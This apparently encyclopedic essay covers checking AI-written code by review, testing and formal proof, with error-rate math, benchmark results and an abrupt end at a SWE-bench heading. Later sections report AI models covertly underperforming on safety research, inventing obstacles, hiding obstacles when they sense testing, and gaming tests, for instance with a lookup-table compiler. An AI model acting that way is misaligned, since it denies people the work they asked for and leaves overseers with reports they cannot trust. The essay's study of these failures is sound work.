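# Reviewing, testing and formally verifying AI-written code to reduce low-level failures

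## Low-level failures and how checking lowers their rate

Software verification means checking that a program does what it should. Programmers have always done this, mostly by reading code and running tests, and in a few cases by mathematical proof. AI systems now write a large share of new software, including much of the software they run on, and they can also do the checking.

A *low-level failure* is one caused by an error in code, tools or hardware. Metz described a typical case in *The New York Times* in autumn 2026. An application writes too much into memory, the excess corrupts other data, and attackers use the opening to break in. The plan for the application may be good, but the machine does not carry it out.

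A wrong design or a wrong goal can do as much damage as a low-level failure, even when every line of code runs as written. Yudkowsky (2006) gives an example of each in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). His example of a wrong design is a story, possibly apocryphal, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. All their tank photographs were taken on cloudy days, and the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. His example of a wrong goal is an imagined group of programmers who build an AI to implement their favourite political system. Yudkowsky calls the tank story a "technical failure", which is easy to confuse with a low-level failure. He means code that "faithfully executes as you programmed it" but does something its programmers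 did not foresee.

A low-level failure can produce a wrong goal. In 2019, a coding error reversed the sign of a language model's reward, so training pushed the model toward the outputs its developers least wanted.

### Reading, testing and proving

Review, testing and formal verification are three ways to check a program, and an error in binary search shows how they differ. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range it searches. At each step it computes the midpoint of two positions, *low* and *high*, as (low + high) / 2. Many programs store these positions as signed 32-bit integers, which can be no larger than 2,147,483,647. If the list has more than about 1.07 billion entries, low + high can exceed that limit. On most machines the sum then wraps around to a negative number, and the program tries to read an entry at a position that does not exist.

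*Reading* means a person or an AI goes through the code and judges whether it is right. Everybody learns the midpoint formula at school, so a reader can easily pass over it. *Testing* means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. The program passes tests on lists of ten and ten million entries, so a tester will find the fault only by trying a list of over a billion.

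*Proving*, or formal verification, starts from a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the midpoint, the specification could be that whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the result lies between low and high. Someone then writes a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every permitted input, and a computer checks each step. Here the proof fails because it requires low + high to fit into 32 bits, which is false for some inputs. The failed step shows where the bug is, and rewriting the formula as low + (high − low) / 2 removes it.

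That account assumes that the arithmetic in the proof matches the arithmetic in the machine. If the person writing the proof had treated computer integers as whole numbers with no upper limit, the computer would have accepted a proof of the faulty formula, and the program would still have failed on a long list. This match is part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold for the running program but that the proof does not itself establish. The trusted base also includes the program that checks the proof and the hardware, unless somebody has verified them separately. Tests have a smaller version of this problem because they exercise the real compiler and the real chip, but they do so only on the inputs that somebody tried.

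### Why small error rates add up

Suppose each change to a program has a probability p of introducing a failure, independently of the others. One change is harmless with probability 1 − p, and N changes are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which for small p is very close to 1 − e^(−Np). What matters is the product Np, the expected number of failures.

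| Failure rate per change | 1,000 changes | 1 million changes | 1 billion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (10^-3) | 63% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in a million (10^-6) | 0.1% | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in 100 million (10^-8) | 0.001% | 1% | almost certain |
| 1 in 100 billion (10^-11) | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 1% |

Whether or not failures are independent, the chance of at least one in N changes is at most Np, where p is the chance that a given change fails. A failure rate of 10^-8 per change therefore keeps the chance of any failure in a million changes at or below 1%.

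A check lowers p by catching some of the faults. If one change in a hundred is faulty and a check catches 90% of the faults, one change in a thousand is still faulty afterwards. Reaching 10^-8 would take five more checks, each catching 90% of the faults that the earlier ones missed. Real checks often fall short of this because they miss the same faults.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and therefore 1,048,575 moves. An error rate of 1% per move would derail such a run after about a hundred moves, so they asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only once it was three votes ahead of any other. In their simplified model, with one right and one wrong candidate, this rule cuts an error rate of one in a thousand per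 move to about one in a billion, which leaves roughly a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole run. The actual run had no errors. The task suits the method because every move has a single right answer and the prompt spelled out the strategy. Even so, two answers for the same move were both wrong more often than chance predicted, until the researchers began to discard overlong and badly formatted responses.

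### AI systems that change themselves

An AI that rewrites its own code may make a very large number of changes, each building on the last. Yudkowsky's chapter is an early discussion of the risk that the AI makes a mistake when it modifies itself. People had objected to him that a powerful AI could simply remove any constraint on its behaviour. He replies that being able to change one's goals does not imply wanting to, and he treats accidental mistakes as the harder question.

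Yudkowsky's answer comes from chip design. Engineers cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after shipping it, so they use formal proof. A human chooses the intermediate steps, a complex theorem-proving program fills in the details, and a simple verifier checks every step. People would miss errors in a proof of ten billion steps, but Yudkowsky argues that with the verifier, such a proof is as reliable as one of ten steps. An AI that could invent designs and verify its steps "with extreme reliability" might keep its goals stable through many self-modifications. The chapter contains no error rate per change and no formula, and Yudkowsky presents the idea as one possible way, which he does not explore in detail.

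The formula above fills part of that gap. With any fixed, independent chance of failure per change, a long enough series of changes almost surely includes a failure. Keeping the total chance of failure at 1% over a billion changes would require a rate near 10^-11 per change, which careful reading by a human or an AI seems unlikely to achieve. If a verifier checks every change against a correct specification, faults in the changes stop accumulating, and most of the remaining risk is in the trusted base. Whether the verifier has a bug is settled once for all billion changes, rather than separately for each one. Hardware risk still grows, because a computer has to carry out each step of each proof, and more steps give a faulty chip more chances to make an error. Yudkowsky's remark about ten billion steps is therefore right about the logic but slightly overstates the reliability of the hardware.

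A series of changes may never fail, even if each one has some chance of failing, provided those chances shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use this to replace proof with statistics. (A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.) Their system adopts a change only if it passes a fresh statistical test, and the tests grow stricter, with a permitted error probability of δ / (k(k + 1)) at attempt k. These probabilities never add up to more than δ, however many attempts follow, so with δ = 5% the chance of ever adopting a change that is no improvement stays below 5%.

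However, a strict test also rejects good changes. In one of their calculations, a test with a 5% error allowance accepts a modest improvement 29% of the time. With the smaller allowance for the tenth attempt, it accepts the same improvement less than 5% of the time. At the millionth attempt, the allowance would be about 5 × 10^-14, and gathering enough evidence to meet it could take a lot of resources.

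Wu and colleagues also simulated a program that tunes its own settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. When the program kept any change that looked better on eight sample problems, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one harmful change, equivalent to an independent risk of about 3.6% per round. With the stricter tests, no run adopted a harmful change, but testing took roughly nine times as many evaluations. Under a tighter accuracy requirement, the eight-problem check made no mistakes either, so the benefit of stricter testing depends heavily on the task.

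*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tests a related method on language-model agents that revise their own prompts, tools and workflows. When every update with a higher validation score was accepted, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates were inferior. The paper's method cut this to 2.78%. That is a large improvement, but about one accepted update in 36 was still inferior, far from one in a million. Both experiments measure performance lost to any cause, not just low-level failures. Both methods also depend on a trusted base. Wu and colleagues assume that the code that runs the tests works correctly and that the system's own changes cannot affect it.

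### How much code AI writes

Amplifying (2026) counted 1.9 million public pull requests (proposed code changes) marked as coming from Anthropic's Claude Code in the week of November 23, 2026, and 286,000 from OpenAI's Codex. The weekly figure for Claude Code was 18,800 the previous December. At one low-level failure per million changes, the two tools together would produce about two failures a week. The rate before any checking is certainly much higher than one per million.

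Estimates of the share of code that AI writes vary widely. AI writes 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to a report reprinted by Human Progress. Anthropic's chief financial officer put the company's figure at "90%-plus", TechSpot reported in 2026. In a DX survey from the first quarter of 2026, developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the code they merged.

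None of these figures is a careful measurement. AI companies like to report large numbers, and in 2025 Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of Anthropic's claim. But the share of code written by AI is clearly rising, and so is the strain on human reviewers. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said he submitted 27 pull requests in one day, all written by Claude. A reviewer reading all 27 in an eight-hour day would have under 18 minutes for each.

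### Cheap proofs and missing specifications

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering by making it cheaper. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day of work and 23 lines of proof per line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than that, and users bear much of the cost. Language models are getting good at writing proofs, and their mistakes do less harm here than in most tasks, because the checker rejects a nonsensical proof and the model can try again. If verification becomes cheap enough, Kleppmann argues, people could stop reading AI-written code, much as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

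The main doubt about proving code correct is that "you can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct," as Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). A social media service has to handle whatever millions of people do on it, and no document defines the right response to all of that. Metz similarly says that somebody must write the specification before an AI can prove anything, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that goes wrong in use.

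These positions differ less than they seem to. Kleppmann himself expects the difficulty to move from the proof to the specification, but he still considers this progress because a specification is much quicker to write. Specifications are probably easier to write for low-level failures. "Never write outside the memory you were given" and "never let a sum overflow" are precise rules that apply to almost any program, whereas nobody can define a correct social network. Vasilescu's objection applies most strongly to behaviour specific to one application, where coding errors can also do harm and no general rule will catch them.

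Even a full proof about source code leaves a good deal underneath it. From the top down, a running program and the guarantee about it rest on these layers:

1. the specification, which may misstate or leave out what people care about;
2. the proof and the proof checker, the program that accepts or rejects it;
3. the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, and the runtime libraries that the program calls;
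4. the operating system, which hands out memory and processor time;
5. the processor's design and its microcode, the layer of instructions inside the chip that carries out its more complex operations;
6. the physical chip, which can compute a wrong result even when its design is right.

An AI system depends on the same six layers, plus its own training and serving software and its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

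## AI review of code by reading it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the main program. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. AI reviewers are now common products that work on whole repositories (a project's files and their history).

### From a change to a list of findings

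Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested ten models as reviewers in a typical setup. Each model gets the repository from before the change, the added and removed lines (the *diff*), and the title and description in which the author states the purpose of the change. It can open files, search and run commands, but nobody tells it whether there is a bug. It then writes a list of findings ranked by severity.

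In between, the model repeatedly issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. It usually starts with the diff and the project's history, then opens the changed files and searches for related code. Reading and searching made up 75% of the steps, and running code made up only 8%.

AI reviewers fail mainly at judging what the code does. Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and raised some finding about that file in 80.2%, but they identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. In one change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, a code comment and the author's description both stated the intended behaviour. The code did something else, but every model accepted it. The models treated the stated intent, which was the nearest thing to a specification, as evidence that the code was right.

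### Detection rates

Yang and colleagues tested models on 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and the other half surfaced later. A bug counted as found if it was among a model's top five findings. Claude Opus 5 found the most, 71.9%, taking about ten minutes and $3 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%. Claude Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that surfaced after merging, even though any human review of those changes had missed them.

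Bug detection was up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from two large private repositories than on the public projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, and this difference accounts for about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the public projects, including the later fixes, during training.

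*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Its best systems found about a third of 174 known defects in 11 Python projects. They used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini in simpler set-ups, which probably explains much of the difference. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), Claude Code, Codex and two other tools found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

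Catching 72% of the faults would cut a rate of one faulty change in 100 to about one in 360. This estimate is probably optimistic, because these benchmarks contain only bugs that somebody eventually found.

### False alarms

Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per change. Yang and colleagues checked only whether any of them matched the known bug, so the others could be real bugs, matters of taste or mistakes.

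*OpenCodeReview* (2026) measured *recall*, the share of known issues that a tool finds, and *precision*, the share of its comments that match a known issue. With two of the models tested, Claude Code had 23–29% recall but only 7–8% precision, or roughly 13 comments for each match. The paper's own system had 12–20% recall and 25–38% precision. Some unmatched comments surely describe real faults that nobody had recorded, so the actual false-alarm rate is lower than the share of unmatched comments.

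Pereira and colleagues also counted comments as useful if they made a valid point about something other than the known defect. By that measure, 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Developers could easily like a tool like this even though it misses most bugs.

The simplest way to deal with false alarms is to rank findings by severity, so that people can stop reading after the first few. This works fairly well, as 89% of the correct findings in Yang and colleagues' tests were among the top three. Another way is to run a second pass that tries to refute each comment. OpenCodeReview's filter drops a comment only if the diff directly contradicts it, so it keeps correct comments that depend on code outside the diff.

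The remaining false alarms reach the code's author, who loses time on them and may stop reading the tool's comments. If an AI acts on the comments without asking anyone, a false alarm can lead to a new bug. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judge that correct code fails its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

### Reasoning function by function

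Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, offers a more disciplined way to read code. It describes a piece of code by a *precondition*, which must hold before the code runs, and a *postcondition*, which will then hold afterwards. For example, if x > 0 before the step y := x + 1, then y > 1 after it. A reviewer can check each function separately, assuming that the functions it calls meet their postconditions.

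Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, write these conditions in ordinary English rather than as formulas and have a language model do the reasoning, without a machine-checked proof. Their system, FM-Agent, works in three steps:

1. It starts from the program's entry points and works down. For each function, the model derives the two conditions largely from how other functions use it. If there are several callers, the precondition has to cover all their situations and the postcondition has to satisfy all of them.
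2. The model goes through the function block by block and writes down what holds after each block. If the result at any exit does not guarantee the postcondition, it records a suspected bug.
3. The model writes an input for the whole program that should trigger the bug, and FM-Agent runs it. After ten failed attempts it drops the suspicion.

A bug in CCC, a C compiler that Anthropic built with Claude Code, shows why it helps to derive a function's specification from its callers. One function checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it rejects any word that does not start with one of 16 characters, so it wrongly rejects the keyword *nullptr*. When a model wrote the specification from the function's code, it copied the mistake. The specification derived from the callers required the function to recognise every reserved keyword, which the code did not do. A four-line C program confirmed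 the bug.

Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four AI-written systems totaling 277,000 lines of code. In about two days it found 522 new bugs, 339 of them in CCC. In an AI-written operating system, for instance, a network function always failed if the time limit was under 10 milliseconds, because integer division rounded the number of loop passes down to zero. The developers of VibeTensor, a machine-learning system, had already run hundreds of tests and had several AI agents review the code, but FM-Agent still found 141 bugs in it.

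A stripped-down version found only 57 bugs in CCC. It lacked both the caller-based specifications and the step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped more.

These counts don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the four systems contain. Running a test removes most false alarms, but no similar check catches the bugs that the model misses in its reasoning. In a preliminary trial, a model correctly predicted the results of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. This 1.4% error rate is fine for finding bugs but much too high for certifying that there are none. Ding and colleagues accept this and do not claim that a function which passes is correct. FM-Agent also cannot yet handle concurrent code, where several parts of a program run at once.

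### Reviewing one's own work

One objection to AI review is that a model that misunderstood a task while writing the code will misunderstand it again while reviewing. A fresh session removes the conversation that led to the mistake, but not the model's gaps in knowledge, which only a different model might fill.

Some models catch nearly all their own coding errors on review, while others miss many of them. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) examined 262 cases in which a model had changed a program's behaviour by mistake while modernising old code. When asked to judge its own result, the model approved the error in 31.7% of cases. Five models approved almost none of their errors, and another five approved between 20% and 100%. One of the models that caught its own errors had also made the most.

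*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge their own code less accurately in the conversation where they wrote it. Models rated the correctness of their own patches (small code changes). When the patch appeared in a fresh conversation, a working patch outscored a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch later in the conversation where it had written it, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect.

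*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found almost no benefit from a fresh session, although Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had argued for one. With 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents, the combined score for precision and recall was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, not a significant difference. This result deserves less weight because Song could not confirm where some of the same-model records came from. The two findings may be compatible, since a conversation could make a model grade bad code more leniently without changing which errors it can find.

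Song found that one review by the original model and one by another model caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the reviewer's strength matters. The study used 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

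| Writer | Correct without review | After review by GPT-5.5 | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures on review, so it did not just repeat its misunderstandings. But when it reviewed the stronger model's work, it broke far more programs than it fixed. No pairing did better than Claude Opus 4.7 writing alone.

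Yang and colleagues also found no advantage in using different models. Three pooled reviews from different models caught slightly fewer bugs than three from GPT-5.6 Sol, and both were only a few points better than a single review. Reviewing in a fresh session is still worthwhile because it takes so little effort. The evidence favours using the strongest available model as the reviewer, even if it also wrote the code.

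### Human review when output doubles

People are the obvious source of an independent second opinion, but they have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

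The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. As before, a human approved about half of all pull requests without commenting.

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one, since developers do not revert a change over a bug that nobody has noticed. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no spending limits on the tools.

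Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that humans other than the pull request's author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The median gap in review rate between pull requests with and without such traces was 8.1 percentage points, but weighting by contributor removed it. However, the review rate was below 30% for people who run fleets of agents.

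### Effort that nobody can see

An AI reviewer can review any number of changes, but how well it does depends on how much work it puts into each one. When Yang and colleagues raised the effort setting of GPT-5.6 Luna from low to maximum, detection rose from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. The user chose the effort in that case, but OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that a model can also do less than it was asked without telling anyone.

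OpenAI's staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist when they used it for safety research. To test this, they gave it pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), a Chinese news report. One version of each task looked like safety research and the other like work on AI capabilities. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The gap was still 5 points when OpenAI left out open refusals, but fell to 0.75 points when it also left out every run in which the model's written reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt.

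In most of the sessions that first drew attention, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy behind the behaviour and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Explicit decisions to hold back in secret were rare in everyday internal use, occurring in 0.25% of safety-related tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks.

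OpenAI did not test code review. Most code gives a model no reason for ethical doubts, but the software that trains and monitors AI systems might, and a careless review of that software could do a lot of harm. Poor effort is also harder to notice in a review than in a programming task, where unfinished code eventually fails to work. A review that reports "no problems found" looks the same whether the code is clean or the model barely read it. Asking for more care might not help, because instructions to be careful widened GPT-6 Astra's gap by 50%.

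A team could measure a reviewer's effort by planting known bugs in the code and counting how many it reports. This works only if the model treats planted bugs like real ones. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs that it can tell when it is being tested, and is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

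## Testing AI-written code

A test depends on which inputs the tester tries and on what counts as a right answer, whereas a review depends on how carefully someone reads the code.

### Five ways to test one function

Take a small C function, *encode*, that compresses data by replacing each run of identical bytes with a count and a value. It turns "aaab" into 3a1b. Suppose an AI wrote it with two faults:

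- The count is a single byte, which can hold at most 255, and the code does not split longer runs. For 256 identical bytes, the count wraps around to 0.
- The code reserves only as much memory for the output as the input takes up. But "abc" becomes 1a1b1c, which is twice as long, so the last three bytes land outside the reserved memory.

An *example test* consists of one input and the output it should produce. The test "aaab" passes because its output, 3a1b, happens to fit exactly. Even "abc" would usually pass, since writing a few bytes out of bounds rarely causes an immediate failure. Example tests take little effort to write and are easy to read, but they mostly find faults that their author thought of, and an AI that failed to handle long runs in the code may also leave them out of the tests.

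A *property-based test* replaces the expected output with a rule that must hold for every input, and uses a generator to produce the inputs. For *encode*, the rule could be that decoding the output gives back the input. When an input breaks the rule, the testing library looks for a smaller one that also breaks it, in this case 256 identical letters. Uniformly random bytes almost never contain such a run, but a generator that repeats one letter up to 1,000 times will trigger the fault within a few tries. The rule can also be too weak. For example, an encoder that turns "aaab" into 1a1a1a1b passes even though it compresses nothing.

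*Fuzzing* runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs. Fuzzers often make these by altering earlier inputs and keeping those that reach new code. A short program called a *harness* feeds each input to the code under test, and the fuzzer reports the inputs that caused a crash. Fuzzers usually work with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which puts guard zones around each block of memory and stops the program when it touches one. With the detector on, "abc" exposes the memory fault immediately. Fuzzing alone misses the wrapped count because it doesn't cause a crash.

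*Differential testing* gives the same inputs to two implementations and reports where their outputs differ. Comparing the new encoder with an older one that splits long runs would expose the wrapped count, if an input contains a long enough run. It misses mistakes that both implementations share, and shared mistakes are more likely if the same model wrote both.

*Mutation testing* measures how well the tests detect faults. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests. For instance, it might change the limit of 255 to 256 in a corrected version of *encode*. If every test still passes, none of them checks that limit. The tool lists the planted faults that the tests missed. Some of these are harmless because the altered program behaves exactly like the original. The method also can't plant a fault in a check that is missing from the code.

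### Agents that build the tests

Writing fuzzing harnesses used to be a job for specialists. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (July 2026), a report by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how an OpenAI model wrote them for zlib, a widely used compression library. The engineers asked the model to find one dangerous class of bug but did not tell it how. Because people have already read zlib's code so thoroughly, the model chose to set up a fuzzing campaign rather than spend effort on reading it again. It compiled zlib with error detectors, turned existing edge-case tests into starting inputs and wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points. It also built variants of the library to reach code that the default build leaves out.

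Zlib already had a public fuzzing harness, which passes random data to its file functions. The model's most successful harness put zlib into valid states that arise only when the operating system cannot take data as fast as zlib writes it. When the model found a crash that required a very unlikely set-up by the calling program, it logged the crash as unreachable and did not pursue it.

According to Trail of Bits, this work would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. The firm did it with OpenAI and was withholding the harness and findings until the bugs were fixed, so its account gives no count of bugs or false alarms.

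There is better data on property-based tests. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. The agent read each module, identified rules that the code was meant to follow based on the code or its documentation, wrote tests for them and decided which failures were real bugs. It produced 984 bug reports. The researchers checked 50 of the higher-ranked reports and judged 56% to be valid, at a cost of about $10 per valid bug. One bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should never return a negative number sometimes did because of rounding.

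Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, had the same agent write tests for harder targets such as databases and compilers, which take whole queries or programs as input. They filed 180 bug reports from these tests, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3. One confirmed type of failure is a wrong answer, which no crash detector would catch. For example, in cronie, a job scheduler, the entry "*/2" in the weekday field means every second day starting from Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual and compared it with cronie's own list of upcoming jobs, which wrongly included midnight on Monday.

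Only 9 (30%) of the 30 failing tests that Naziri and colleagues examined by hand had found real bugs. This isn't directly comparable with the 56% for the Python packages, because the Python sample contained only failures that the agent had already judged to be bugs. Specialised fuzzers still reached more of the code in PostgreSQL and the compilers than the AI-written tests did. But fuzzers mainly look for crashes, and most of the bugs that the AI-written tests found were wrong results, so it makes sense to use both.

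### What a clean series of tests proves

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1 in 10,000, a series of 1,000 tests passes about 90% of the time despite the bug, as Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. To get an upper bound on p from a clean series, find the failure rate at which such a series would have only a 5% chance:

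(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For a hundred million (10^8) runs without a failure, the bound is about 3 × 10^-8.

This bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. *Encode* could handle 10^8 random strings correctly and still fail on every scanned page with a white margin, because the margin is one long run of identical bytes. The bound also covers only failures that the test can detect, and only one version of the program, so the count starts again from zero after a change.

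*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that testing cannot establish the failure rates that aircraft need. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10^10 hours, seeing a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method practical. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, just finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the required rate would take 340,000 years.

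Faster machines weaken this argument for small pieces of code. If the aircraft system handles ten inputs a second, its failure rate per input must be below about 2.8 × 10^-15. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes roughly 10^15 runs without a failure. Butler and Finelli assumed a tenth of a second per test, and at that speed 10,000 processor cores would need about 340 years. At a microsecond per test, which is realistic for a function like *encode* on short inputs, the same cores would need about 30 hours.

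Running tests on more cores does not help find faults that build up over time. If a program slowly leaks memory and crashes after a month, 10,000 one-hour runs will not reveal the crash. More cores also do not make the test inputs realistic or supply the correct outputs. Ashmore's (2014) summary in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* seems fair: software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

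### Code that satisfies only the tests

The 3/n rule applies only if nobody fitted the program to the test inputs, which is often untrue of AI-written code. A model that trains on tests, or keeps editing until they pass, gets the same reward for a correct program as for one that merely passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents exploiting this by changing the tests, writing code that works only for the visible test inputs, or reasoning about how the grader works.

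In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat to pass tests. They altered tests to contradict the task description and told the models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by cheating. When they changed one expected result in each task of SWE-bench, a collection of real bug fixes from open-source projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks. On programming-contest problems, it passed only 2.9%. The more elaborate tricks included returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and counting the calls to a function in order to change its answer on a later call.

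Some countermeasures greatly reduce cheating. On contest problems with two contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, the rate was still 54% with the strictest instructions, but it fell to 9% when the model had the option to hand the task back to a human. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks, which can be solved without cheating.

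Newer models still cheat. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a different set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

A program can also pass its tests and be wrong even when the agent hasn't cheated. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. Every leading model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code.

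In the most blatant case, an agent wrote a C compiler that looked up the right outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table instead of compiling code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

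Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) similarly notes that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of gaming. The distinction hardly matters for low-level failures, because the program is wrong either way, but it does matter for the remedy. Showing the agents tests of combined features cut the gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

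Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can make deliberate gaming more common. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which such training raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

An extensive test suite can still leave out a whole category of behaviour. CCC, the Claude-written C compiler in which FM-Agent found 339 bugs, passes a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. Zhao and colleagues found that it also accepts invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so it gave Claude no reason to make CCC reject invalid ones.

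### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

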